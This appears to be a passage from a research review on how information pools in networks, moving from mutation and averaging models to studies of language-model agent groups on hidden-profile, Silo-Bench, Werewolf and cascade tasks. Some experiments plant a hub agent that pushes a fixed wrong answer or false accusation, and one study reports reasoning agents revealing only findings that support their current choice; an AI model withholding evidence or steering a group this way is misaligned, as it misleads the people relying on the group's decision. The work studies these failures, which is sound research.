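Hearing from more chains stops helping if the receiver is even slightly unsure how messages mutate. Suppose that at each step a yes turns into a no with probability 0.10 and a no into a yes with probability 0.05. After 20 steps, about 36 per cent of messages say yes if yes is correct, and 32 per cent if no is correct. With several thousand chains, a receiver who knows these probabilities could easily tell which answer is correct. But if the second probability is 0.06, about 36 per cent of messages say yes even when no is correct. Jackson and colleagues prove that if the receiver is uncertain about the ratio of the two mutation rates over any continuous range, however narrow, it learns nothing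 in the limit of long chains, no matter how many chains it hears from.

A later paper, *Learning through the grapevine and the impact of the breadth and depth* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2022), examines how a messaging platform could help users who simply believe the majority of the messages they receive. In its example, a tree, everyone hears from three others and messages travel up to four steps. The correct message is 1, and each step turns a 1 into a 0 with probability 0.15 but never the reverse. The user at the root receives 58 true messages and 63 false ones. If the platform stops messages after three steps, 22 true and 18 false ones remain. If it instead lets everyone hear from only two others, the illustration shows 19 true and 12 false ones, because fewer sources are far away. This second result is better than the assumed error rates would give on average, which is about 16 true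 and 15 false messages.

A limit on distance is the better tool, because it removes only the messages that are more likely to be false than true. If μ₁₀ is the larger mutation rate and the correct message is 1, a message is more likely to be true than false as long as

Mᵀ > (1 − μ₀₁/μ₁₀)/2.

With mutation rates of 0.10 and 0.03, this holds for up to seven steps. A platform that enforces such a limit has no reason to restrict how many people users hear from. If a platform can't track how far a message has travelled, which may happen especially when it encrypts messages, it can instead limit how many people each user forwards a message to. WhatsApp set this limit at five. At the same mutation rates, if a fifth of messages survive each step, true messages outnumber false ones on average as long as people hear from fewer than 4.6 others. If nearly every message survives, the limit falls below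 one, which is too low to leave much of a network.

These limits help only because the users take every message at face value. If errors are equally likely in both directions, even distant messages are slightly more likely to be true than false, and Jackson and colleagues' argument for limits no longer holds. Someone who knew the error rates and how far each message had travelled would always do better with more messages.

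Missing messages can be informative too. Suppose relayers pass on 90 per cent of positive findings but only 60 per cent of negative ones, without changing any of them. Of 1,000 findings that each go through three relayers, about 729 arrive if all are positive and 216 if all are negative. A receiver who knows how many findings there were can tell these cases apart just by counting the messages that arrive. Jackson and colleagues show that if mutations are equally likely in both directions, a receiver at the end of long chains learns almost as much from either the number of messages or their content, whichever is more informative, as from both together.

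### When most agents start with no opinion

DeGroot averaging assumes that everyone has a private signal at the start. On many topics, such as a new product or a new kind of loan, most people have no opinion until somebody tells them about it. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) adapts the rule to this case. Agents without an opinion stay silent until a neighbour has one, then adopt that opinion, or the average if several neighbours have one. From then on, they average their own opinion with those of neighbours who have one.

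The final consensus is still a weighted average of the original signals, but a signal's weight now depends on how much of the network it reaches before any other signal does. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the weight is approximately this share of the network, counting each agent in proportion to its number of links. The approximation is best when few agents lie on the borders between areas first reached by different signals.

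Suppose seven agents stand in a line and only the first two have signals. After one round, the first two agents both hold the average of their signals, but the third has adopted the second agent's original signal, which it then passes down the line. When all seven agree, the second agent's signal has a weight of 0.84 and the first agent's has 0.16, so the two signals have an effective sample size of 1.4. If all seven agents had signals, the effective sample size on the same line would be 6.8.

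The loss can be far greater in a large network. Banerjee and colleagues construct one from a ring and a branching tree inside it, whose outermost branches connect to evenly spaced points on the ring. With 20 levels of branching, the ring has about ten billion agents, and neighbouring connection points are more than 3,000 steps apart. Crossing the tree takes at most 42 steps. Suppose ten agents chosen at random have signals. Almost certainly, all ten are on the ring. The one closest to a connection point is, on average, about 150 steps closer than the next. Its signal therefore usually crosses the tree and reaches every other connection point before any other signal enters the tree, and it ends up with nearly all the weight. But no agent has more than three neighbours, so if everyone had a signal, no agent would have noticeable influence, and by Golub and Jackson's theorem the group would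 be accurate in the limit.

Such extreme failures require an unusual network. Banerjee and colleagues prove that if agents mostly have links to others nearby, plus a few random long-distance ones, and the few signals start in random places, the variance of the consensus is at most a constant multiple of the variance under equal weights. They also simulated the process on maps of who exchanges advice with whom in 75 Indian villages, with an average of 216 households each, giving signals to between 2 and 30 random households. On average, the effective sample size was 22.4 per cent below the number of signals. The loss was larger in villages where the signals' territories were more unequal in size. Inequality in the number of links, which matters most when everyone is informed, did not significantly predict the loss.

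Losses were higher when the signals started close together. When 20 signals came from only three areas of a village, the loss rose to 34.4 per cent, leaving the equivalent of about 13 signals. A signal in the middle of a cluster is surrounded by others, so it reaches hardly anyone first. This counts against a common practice of giving new information to a few well-connected people who also know one another. The study simulated learning on real village networks, so the figures show how much information would be lost if people followed this rule.

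Agents who average also don't learn how many signals their consensus is based on. In a large population where everyone starts with a signal, this hardly matters, because the average is almost exact. When few agents start with a signal, an agent would want to know whether the group's estimate is based on 3 signals or 30.

### What source labels repair

All these weighting problems disappear if agents pass on each signal with the name of whoever first observed it. Each agent then keeps a list of named signals, adds any new names it hears, and ignores repeats. If the network is connected and every message arrives intact, everyone has the full list after as many rounds as the longest distance between two agents. Each signal counts once, whatever route it took, and the length of the list shows how much evidence there is. Li and Tan (2016), in *Learning in Local Networks*, attribute a system of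 this kind to Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar (2014), in *Dynamics of information exchange in endogenous social networks*. Agents who use it and also know the network can form correct beliefs.

Labelling signals by source makes messages longer. An agent who averages sends one number however large the group is, whereas a list of signals from 1,000 sources has 1,000 entries, which every agent must store and compare with its neighbours' lists. Banerjee and colleagues consider labels an excellent way to count signals when there are few, but think that people would soon find them too demanding. They also describe a less demanding method in which agents average a second number, the share of people who had a signal at the start. However, everyone would have to begin counting before the first signal reached them, which is implausible for a topic they have never heard of.

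Labels also have to be correct, and even a correct label does not repair a mutated signal. But a receiver who gets two conflicting versions under the same label at least knows that something went wrong.

### Agents who know only their own neighbourhood

Without labels, agents can still remove some repetition if they remember what their neighbours said before and know which of them talk to each other. Li and Tan (2020), in *Locally Bayesian learning in networks*, study agents who know only their neighbours and the links among them, and who reason as if nobody else existed. Each agent works out what a neighbour should believe, given the reports both have heard. If the neighbour reports something different, the agent treats the difference as a new, independent signal.

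This method gives correct beliefs on what Li and Tan call a social quilt, a network of groups joined in a tree structure, where all the members of each group are linked to one another. A signal can then enter each group by only one route, and everyone in the group recognises it as the same signal. On any other network, some combinations of signals lead agents to incorrect beliefs.

The simplest failure is double counting. On a ring of four agents, agent 3 hears agent 1's signal through both agent 2 and agent 4, and counts it twice because it doesn't know that agent 1 exists. The copies then travel on around the ring, and the agents count them again. Li and Tan's earlier draft shows that the number of copies grows steadily over time on a single ring, but exponentially on several connected rings. The whole group can then come to believe one wrong signal, however many correct ones there are.

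A link between agents 2 and 4 causes a different mistake. These two now know that they both heard agent 1's signal, so they rightly don't change their beliefs when they hear it from each other. But agent 3 thinks that each had its own signal, and expects both to become more confident after hearing from the other. When they don't, agent 3 concludes that each must have received new opposing evidence. Its opinion then swings back and forth without settling.

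Repetition is harmless if evidence is never wrong and only rules possibilities out. If someone hears twice that the keys are not in the kitchen, the second report changes nothing. Li and Tan prove in their draft that, with evidence of this kind, the same local method gives correct beliefs on every network.

There is some evidence that people try to avoid double counting. *Treasure Hunt* (Mobius, Phan and Szeidl, 2015) reports a field experiment in which members of a real social network received noisy clues. It compares a model in which people count a clue again each time it arrives by a different route with one in which they keep track of its source. According to Li and Tan, the data fit the second model better. But the clues travelled no more than two steps in conversation, and became less reliable when people passed them on. Over such short distances few clues can arrive by several routes,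 so keeping track of sources can do little about the larger loss: most people never hear most of the clues.

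## Do language-model agents pool the facts that each of them holds?

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile in 1985 to test whether discussion brings out facts that only one group member holds when the shared facts are misleading, and often it does not. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) summarise research showing that people are more likely to mention and repeat a fact that several of them know than one that only one of them knows. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups discussed far more shared facts than private ones, and that they identified the right option less often than groups whose members all had all the facts.

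Chance alone would produce some of this bias toward shared facts. Suppose each of four people independently mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3. A fact that all four know then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, compared with 0.3 for a fact that only one knows.

Researchers now run the same test on language-model agents. An agent here is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that receives messages, keeps some memory, and sends messages or takes other actions. A developer might give one agent the network logs of a failing computer system and another the sensor readings, and expect them to find the fault together.

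### The evacuation task

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of hidden-profile tasks called HiddenBench. In one of them, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate after heavy rain. All four know these seven facts:

- A bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies.
- A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers.
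- A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, where a school is usable but lacks privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails.

North Hill looks like the worst choice. But each leader also holds one fact alone.

| Leader | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the level of the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
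| 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck |

The first two facts together imply that the river will flood the bridge, and the last two imply that fire has closed the tunnel. The driveway to North Hill is still open, so North Hill is correct. Someone who doesn't know where the truck was going can't infer anything about East Town from the fire. Like the matching coins, these facts are complements, so the leaders cannot make up for unshared facts by exchanging opinions.

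### How groups of agents did

HiddenBench has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from experiments on people, and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, write 200 more. They tested each of the 200 on GPT-4.1 agents, which voted without discussion in ten sessions where each agent had all the facts and ten where each had only its own. They kept the 57 tasks on which the agents were right at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time with only their own. The screening did not use results from discussion, so it did not favour tasks on which discussion fails.

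Li and colleagues then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, including the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models of 2025. Single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time. When the facts were distributed among a group, agents were right 8 to 22 per cent of the time before discussion, depending on the model. Discussion helped, but groups were still right only 30.1 per cent of the time after it. Most of the tasks have three options, so choosing at random would have done slightly better.

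Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, scoring 67 per cent after discussion and 98 per cent when it had all the facts, while GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that did well alone did not reliably do well in groups.

Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who chatted for up to 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

| Share choosing correctly | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
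|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.125 | 0.385 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.008 | 0.233 | 0.733 |

The GPT-4.1 agents were better than people at solving the tasks when given all the facts, but worse at solving them together. Discussion closed 54 per cent of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31 per cent for the agents.

### Failing to reveal facts, or failing to use them

A group can fail because nobody mentions the decisive facts or because nobody draws the right conclusion from them. To tell these causes apart, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks. In one version, every agent had to state everything it knew in its first message. In another, an extra agent summarised what the others had said in each round.

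A third version used a structured protocol. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty.

| Accuracy on 18 tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Free discussion with summaries | 0.24 | 0.71 |
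| Structured protocol | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Everything revealed at the start | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Since the agents were nearly always right once all the facts had been shared, their main problem was failing to share them. A summary cannot add a fact that nobody has mentioned, which may be why it helped GPT-4.1 so little. In the transcripts, agents using weaker models often agreed on an option before anyone had mentioned the private facts. Agents using the best models pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked for more.

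However, the free-discussion scores in the table are oddly low. Li and colleagues picked 15 of these 18 tasks at random, so the scores should be fairly close to the averages across all 65 tasks, which were about 0.34 for GPT-4.1 and 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The structured protocol therefore probably helps less than the table suggests, though its scores of 0.73 to 0.80 are still well above those averages. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored 0.74 with the protocol, compared with 0.39 in free discussion on the full benchmark.

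Longer discussions did not solve the problem. On the three tasks that people also attempted, GPT-4.1 agents were right 11 per cent of the time after 5 rounds, 23 per cent after 15 and 13 per cent after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions entrench a wrong consensus, but the margins of error are too wide to confirm the drop after round 15.

Larger groups did worse in the same study, where the gain from discussion fell from 35 percentage points with three agents to less than one with seven. The figures for five, six and seven agents come from only five new tasks each, and groups of six did better than groups of five. Larger groups also face a harder problem, because the tasks are meant to require every private fact. If each agent independently reveals its fact with probability 0.7, all the facts come out 34 per cent of the time with three agents but only 8 per cent of the time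 with seven. Accuracy can therefore fall as groups grow even if each agent is just as likely to reveal its fact.

### Should the agents have known that their facts differed?

HiddenBench's agents were not told that their facts differed, and they were instructed to reply in one or two sentences. An agent that assumes the others have the same facts has little reason to repeat them. One could therefore object that the benchmark measures whether agents suspect that their facts differ, and provides little evidence about whether they can pool facts when they know they need to.

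Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on the same three tasks. Asking the agents to be cooperative left accuracy between 0.20 and 0.24. Telling them that their information differed raised it to 0.37, and telling them to share everything raised it to 0.47. Agents given all the facts from the start reached 0.73, so not being told that their information differed explains only part of this model's failure.

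Newer models did much better when they were given both the warning and an easy way to share facts. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench in August and September 2026 on models including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. They told each agent that it held private information and that the answer might depend on what others knew. Every reply also had a line for sharing a private fact with the group. Discussion then brought large gains. But this set-up removes most of the difficulty, because each agent has only one private fact and needs to fill in that line only once.

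Without such help, recent models can still fail badly. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, kept HiddenBench's original instructions and tested the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with its reasoning mode off. Its groups voted correctly 24.6 per cent of the time, while the model was right 89.7 per cent of the time when given all the facts. A text search found only 1.7 per cent of private facts stated in full, although it would have missed paraphrases. Asking agents to state their evidence before recommending anything helped an older model, Llama 3.1 8B, raising the share of correct decisions based on its discussions from 31 to 56 per cent, but made no clear difference for Qwen2.5 7B.

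The objection is therefore largely right about the 30.1 per cent figure, which describes agents that nobody has warned that their information differs. Someone who builds a group of agents usually knows this and can warn them. But a warning may not be enough when an agent's private facts contradict its current opinion.

Mansuri and colleagues show this with a hiring task of their own, in which five agents compare two candidates and every finding counts equally. The shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. In the hardest version, each agent also holds one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger. So each agent sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, but the combined findings favour the stronger by eleven to eight.

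The agents had three rounds, enough to reveal all their findings one at a time, but models that reason before answering tended to reveal findings that supported their current choice. If every agent reveals only its finding for the weaker candidate, each sees eight findings for that candidate and three for the other, so the discussion makes the wrong choice look better. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model that does not reason first, was more likely to reveal enough evidence to settle the question. It used that evidence less well, yet gained more from discussion. Turning reasoning off, or down to the lowest available setting, also increased the gain from discussion in all six models that Mansuri and colleagues tested this way.

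People seem to reveal their own ideas more readily than language-model agents do, at least in a puzzle where the group must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) tracked cards that only one member had chosen before the discussion. People almost always brought up such cards early, while groups of language-model agents often never mentioned them.

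### Steering the discussion

The structured protocol gives every group the same steps. Consilience, which Babu and colleagues introduced in August 2026, instead adds a controller that chooses the next step after each message. Every agent first reports a probability for each option. The controller then works with six measures:

- how uncertain the group is on average
- how much the agents disagree
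- how repetitive the latest message was
- how much new evidence it added
- how long the discussion has become
- whether the group is agreeing too soon.

The last measure is positive if, early in the discussion, the average probability of one option exceeds 0.7 and the latest message added little evidence. The score for the state of the discussion is a weighted sum of all six measures.

The controller can ask an agent to challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or give brief evidence. The first two requests go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's average, and the other two go to the agent who has spoken least. In the simplest version, fixed rules allow a vote only when a minimum number of rounds has passed, one option is well ahead, disagreement is low, and the group is not agreeing too soon. In another version, a language model decides when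 to vote.

Before each step, the program also tries every possible request and compares their scores. If the controller's choice scores below the best request by more than a set margin, the program uses the best one instead. Babu and colleagues use earlier discussions to set the margin so that the controller's choice falls within it with a chosen probability. They acknowledge that this guarantee concerns only the score and does not make the final answer more likely to be right. The guarantee also seems of limited use, since a program that has already tried every request could always take the best one.

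Babu and colleagues tested Consilience on HiddenBench with 12 models, from the small Qwen3-0.6B (2025) to DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026). With the fixed rules, groups chose correctly 83 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 27 per cent when agents simply took turns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 43 to 100 per cent. The 83 per cent average was also higher than the 70 per cent that agents reached with all the facts but no discussion, which suggests that going through the evidence step by step helped them use it.

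The controller is probably not the only reason for Consilience's results. Consilience's instructions label each private fact as visible only to the agent that holds it and tell agents to share relevant evidence, whereas HiddenBench's original instructions do neither. Average accuracy was 88 per cent with all types of request, and it never fell below 83 per cent when Babu and colleagues removed one type at a time. It fell most when they removed either of the two types sent to the quietest agent. A fairer comparison would give Consilience's instructions to agents that simply take turns.

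Stopping at the right time may matter more than which request the program chooses. In a test with Qwen3-8B, where the program chose at random among requests within the margin, versions that stopped after three to five rounds were right 63 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for versions that continued for nearly ten rounds. The gain from Consilience was much smaller on a second set of tasks, in which travellers with different preferences choose a trip. The best version was right 67 per cent of the time on these tasks, compared with 50 per cent for agents taking turns.

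A language model can also get people to share facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups working on a hidden profile revealed an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate without a facilitator and 2.3 when a language model facilitated the whole group. But Imel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such a facilitator increased sharing without improving the final choice.

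### When the facts arrive but the answer is still wrong

HiddenBench's facts are few and easy to combine. In other tasks, agents exchange plenty of information but fail at a later stage. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the data for 30 computing problems, such as finding the largest number in a list, among 2 to 100 agents. Of three open models from 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9 per cent of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9 per cent and Qwen3-Next 8.2 per cent. On the hardest problems, groups of 50 or more agents never succeeded.

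Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather the information but cannot combine it. Their main evidence is that, on the simplest problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit but was fully right only 62 per cent of the time. This evidence is indirect, because an answer can be nearly right even when the agents never received some of the data.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, checked directly which facts reached the agent that had to answer. In one task, one agent had an error code and another had a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries. Messages could contain at most 64 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Two Qwen3.5 models were right in 74 of 100 cases when the second agent, not knowing the code, sent as many entries as would fit, and in all 100 when the first agent sent the code before the second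 replied.

Asking first works only if the first agent sends the code. A small Gemma 4 model left it out in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first did not improve its results. Asking first was unnecessary when Chu and Shen compressed the manual enough to fit into one message. But with 1,024 entries, the larger Qwen3.5 model answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly despite receiving the whole manual. It answered all 25 correctly when it could reason for longer.

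Revealing more private facts can do harm if those facts are misleading. Imel and colleagues point out that HiddenBench has no such cases. When they gave Qwen2.5 7B only the private facts from the benchmark's tasks, the model was right 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent when it had all the facts. A method could therefore score well on HiddenBench just by favouring facts that few agents know.

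One experiment used 60 decision problems, each with five facts that support the right option, three that support a wrong one and four that are irrelevant, and varied which facts were private. A final decision-maker saw only a short record of the discussion. When the misleading facts were shared and the useful ones private, filling the record with the rarest facts first gave 90 to 97 per cent accuracy. When the useful facts were shared and the misleading ones private, the same method gave 18 to 40 per cent.

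Recording who had stated each fact also misled the models in the same problems. When all twelve facts were on record and the useful ones had been private, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 73 per cent of the time if the record named everyone who had stated each fact, and 97 per cent of the time if it did not. The models gave extra weight to facts that all four agents had stated, even though Imel and colleagues had given all four the same sentence. Labels that instead named the original source would have shown that the four statements were copies of one.

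## Do the network results hold for networks of language-model agents?

In HiddenBench's discussions, every agent reads every other agent's messages. When each agent instead reads messages from only a few neighbours, the classical theorems predict how quickly the agents will agree, what they will agree on and which agents will determine the outcome. Experiments with language-model agents support the prediction about speed. The predictions about the outcome have been less reliable, and have been most accurate when researchers first measured how the agents respond to their neighbours.

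### How fast agents agree, and on what

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) compares DeGroot averaging with the behaviour of networks of 20 agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. A first prompt told each agent to love the topic, hate it or be neutral. In each later round, agents saw their own last message and those of their neighbours. The prompt told "self-confident" agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 0.8 and "open-minded" agents to give theirs 0.6, with the rest split equally among their neighbours. A separate model scored every message from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

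The agents usually converged. The standard deviation of their scores started at about 0.4 in the discussions of Bitcoin, and it ended at 0.083 on average over 315 runs on all topics. It ended about twice as high, at 0.165, when the prompts described the two characters without giving numerical weights.

Averaging also predicts how long this takes. If λ₂ is the second-largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the weight matrix, disagreement should halve every

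ln 2 / (−ln λ₂)

rounds, which is 3.1 rounds for λ₂ = 0.8 and 6.6 for λ₂ = 0.9. The halving times that Yazici and colleagues measured were close to this curve.

The influence-weighted average of the agents' first opinions predicted their final opinions poorly. It was typically off by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it identified the final stance (for, neutral or against) 32 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The outcome depended much more on the topic. Groups that started with a large majority in favour of Bitcoin could still end up against it, while groups discussing veganism tended to drift towards favouring it.

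A small change to the rule would produce both results. Suppose that in each round an agent takes 95 per cent of its new opinion from the usual weighted average and 5 per cent from a fixed view of the topic that all copies of the model share. All opinions then converge to the shared view, wherever they started. After 80 rounds, the initial opinions have a total weight of 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2 per cent. Yet for λ₂ = 0.8, the halving time falls only from 3.1 rounds to 2.5. A pull that barely changes the speed of agreement can therefore determine what the agents agree on. If the question had a correct answer, this pull would be a shared bias, which adding agents would not reduce.

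The experiment may exaggerate the problem, though. An agent prompted to impersonate a Bitcoin hater has no evidence for its opinion, so it has little reason to keep it. Agents with numerical evidence followed the theory more closely in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026, not the Silo-Bench team). These agents started with noisy estimates of an unknown number. After the researchers had fitted how strongly each agent held on to its first estimate, an influence-weighted average of the estimates explained 74 per cent of the variation in the groups' final answers, compared with 28 per cent for a plain average.

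### Exposure and realised influence

Classical models assume that an agent takes in everything its neighbours send. Liu and colleagues argue that language-model agents cannot, because their attention is limited, and so distinguish what an agent is exposed to from what actually influences it. Let Wᵢⱼ be the share of agent i's incoming messages that come from source j, and let πⱼ be the source's "social power", a score that is higher if well-connected agents hear from it. The product qᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ · πⱼ measures how prominent j is for i. The realised influence of j on i is then

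Cᵢⱼ = qᵢⱼ^(1/β) / Σₖ qᵢₖ^(1/β),

where β is the attention width. For an agent with three sources whose scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the formula gives these weights:

| Attention width β | First source | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The matrix C then replaces the fixed weights in DeGroot averaging. This is consistent with Golub and Jackson's theorem, which covers any set of weights, but knowing the network is no longer enough to tell who has influence.

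Liu and colleagues prove that narrow attention limits a group's effective sample size. Suppose all agents pay most attention to the same hub, and the hub pays most attention to one particular agent. Let ρ be the largest share of attention that anyone gives to sources other than its favourite. Everyone outside this pair then has a combined influence of at most ρ. The two members of the pair have at least 1 − ρ between them, so their squared influence weights sum to at least (1 − ρ)²/2, and

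effective sample size ≤ 2/(1 − ρ)².

This is at most 8 if ρ is no more than one half, and it approaches 2 as attention narrows. The limit does not depend directly on the size of the group, but ρ can grow with group size because many minor sources can together receive a lot of attention. If the favourite source always scores twice as high as the next, a width of 0.18 is narrow enough to guarantee the limit when agents hear from up to 23 sources. With 10,000 sources, the width has to be below about 0.07.

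With very wide attention, each agent gives all its sources equal weight. If links run both ways and agent i has dᵢ of them, the effective sample size approaches

(Σdᵢ)² / Σdᵢ².

This equals the number of agents only if everyone has the same number of links. On a star it is still below 4, so wide attention does not solve the problem of a hub. Liu and colleagues conclude that full accuracy requires two-way links and an equal number per agent, but their proof assumes two-way links. Some one-way networks do just as well. For example, all agents have equal influence on a ring where each agent hears only itself and the agent before it.

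To remove the imbalance, Liu and colleagues give every source a divisor, which starts at one. After each round, a source's divisor is multiplied by the total weight the source received, so a total of three triples it. All listeners then divide the source's weight by the new divisor and rescale their weights to sum to one. Repeating this on a suitable network brings every source's total towards one. When the totals reach one, all agents have equal influence and the effective sample size is the size of the group. Equal influence is best only if all signals are equally accurate. The same method can aim for other weights, but this requires knowing which agents are more accurate.

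### What the experiments on attention show

Liu and colleagues tested these ideas on groups of agents that mostly ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. In the hidden-profile tasks from HiddenBench, they also made the hub insist on a fixed wrong answer and ignore everyone else. Groups of eight, with five rounds of discussion, were right this often:

| | Narrow attention (β = 0.1) | Wide attention (β = 10) |
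|---|---|---|
| Wrong hub | 8% | 73% |
| Wrong hub, equalised influence | 67% | 60% |
| No wrong hub | 58% | 72% |
| No wrong hub, equalised influence | 68% | 77% |

In groups of 24 whose hub was wrong, accuracy rose from 5 to 77 per cent as attention widened, so making the group larger did not weaken the hub's influence.

In these experiments, "attention" is a setting, β, in the researchers' software and is not passed to the language model. For each agent, the software ranks the other agents by their realised influence, shows messages from the top of the list until they cover 90 per cent of total influence, and withholds the rest. With narrow attention, an agent receives only the hub's message. The results therefore show what happens when software withholds messages, but they do not show that a language model ignores messages it has received. Testing that would require showing agents all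 the messages and measuring which ones changed their answers.

Most of the damage also depends on the planted hub, since narrow attention causes a drop of 65 percentage points with the hub but only 13 without it. The averaging theory cannot fully explain the recovery under wide attention. Under DeGroot averaging, a hub that listens to nobody eventually converts everyone who hears it, however wide their attention. The agents probably recovered because they had only five rounds and could pool the facts in one another's messages, as their prompt told them to.

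A version of the party game Werewolf helps separate the effect of a bad source from the effect of lacking good ones. Each villager knows one true alibi, and the alibis together identify the werewolf, who occupies the hub and accuses somebody else. With narrow attention, the villagers never caught the werewolf. With wide attention, groups of six caught it 87 per cent of the time and groups of 16 did so 59 per cent of the time. When the werewolf made no false accusation, groups of six with narrow attention caught it 71 per cent of the time, but groups of 16 did so only 16 per cent of the time. The larger groups failed mainly because the alibis never reached most villagers, and equalising influence helped them much less than the groups of six.

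Hearing from more agents does not always improve accuracy. When Liu and colleagues repeated the HiddenBench test with Llama-3.1-8B and no wrong hub, accuracy fell from 55 to 33 per cent as attention widened. The model seems to have had trouble using the longer prompts. In a debate task where agents could answer from their own knowledge, widening attention raised accuracy only from 30 to 37 per cent, even with a wrong hub. Equalising influence can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 87 to 48 per cent in Werewolf groups of six with wide attention.

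A third experiment tested whether the position of the capable agents matters. Each agent had to choose a colour that differed from its neighbours' colours. Two agents ran the 7-billion-parameter model and the others ran a weaker version with 1.5 billion. In groups of 16, an average of 9.3 links joined agents of the same colour when the stronger agents had the most links, and 15.1 when they had the fewest. The difference grew from 1.5 links in groups of eight to 10.6 in groups of 50. It was about the same when Liu and colleagues ignored social power or equalised influence, so it provides little support for their account of attention. A simpler explanation is that an agent with many neighbours has more conflicts to avoid, so its mistakes can create more same-colour links.

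### Predicting a cascade from one agent

Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times while changing one detail of its situation. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) used this method to predict how posts spread among 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B, another small open model. The posts were four short political statements, such as "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." A few randomly chosen agents shared a post at the start. Whenever more of an agent's contacts had shared it, the agent was told how many contacts it had and how many of them had shared the post, and then decided whether to share it too. Agents had no memory of earlier decisions and never took a post back.

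Baumann and Starnini first measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have done so. They asked the model 200 times for each combination, for numbers of contacts up to 155. An agent with m sharing contacts has had up to m chances to share, so the probability that it has shared by then is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) · (1 − f(2, k)) · … · (1 − f(m, k)).

If f is 0.2 at each of the first three steps, for example, F is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49.

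The second step goes from one agent to the whole network. Let q be the probability that the agent at the end of a random link shares the post. For any q, one can calculate how many of an agent's contacts are likely to share the post, use F to find the probability that the agent shares it, and average over all agents to get a new value of q. Starting with q at zero and repeating this until q stops changing gives the final size of the cascade. The method assumes that the network has few short loops.

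These predictions closely matched the full simulations on sparse random networks, denser random networks and networks with hubs. They also matched the tipping points, where a few more initial sharers make a post spread to most of the network. On the networks with hubs, a post reached at least half of the agents once 6 to 15 per cent of them shared it at the start, depending on the post.

The predictions failed when Baumann and Starnini ignored how many contacts an agent has and used a single average response for all agents. The number of contacts affected sharing even when the fraction that had shared was the same, although classical threshold models often assume that only the fraction matters. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so, but when 20 of 100 had, it shared with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. On the networks with hubs,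 only 11 per cent of agents had ten or more contacts, but 94 per cent of the different contact counts were ten or more. A simple average over those counts therefore gave these agents 94 per cent of the weight. Since they share readily, using the average response led to the prediction that a post would spread through the network from almost no initial sharers.

Measuring how agents respond in one large group does not show how posts will spread when agents have fewer contacts. An agent with about 150 contacts becomes more likely than not to share a post once roughly 12 to 18 of them, or about a tenth, have shared it. If the same fraction applied to agents with five contacts, one sharing contact would be enough and every post would spread everywhere, but if the same number applied, they could never reach it and posts would hardly spread at all. There is no simple correction, because the error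 depends on the post as well as the network. On the sparsest network, the average response overestimated how contagious three posts were and underestimated the one about guns.

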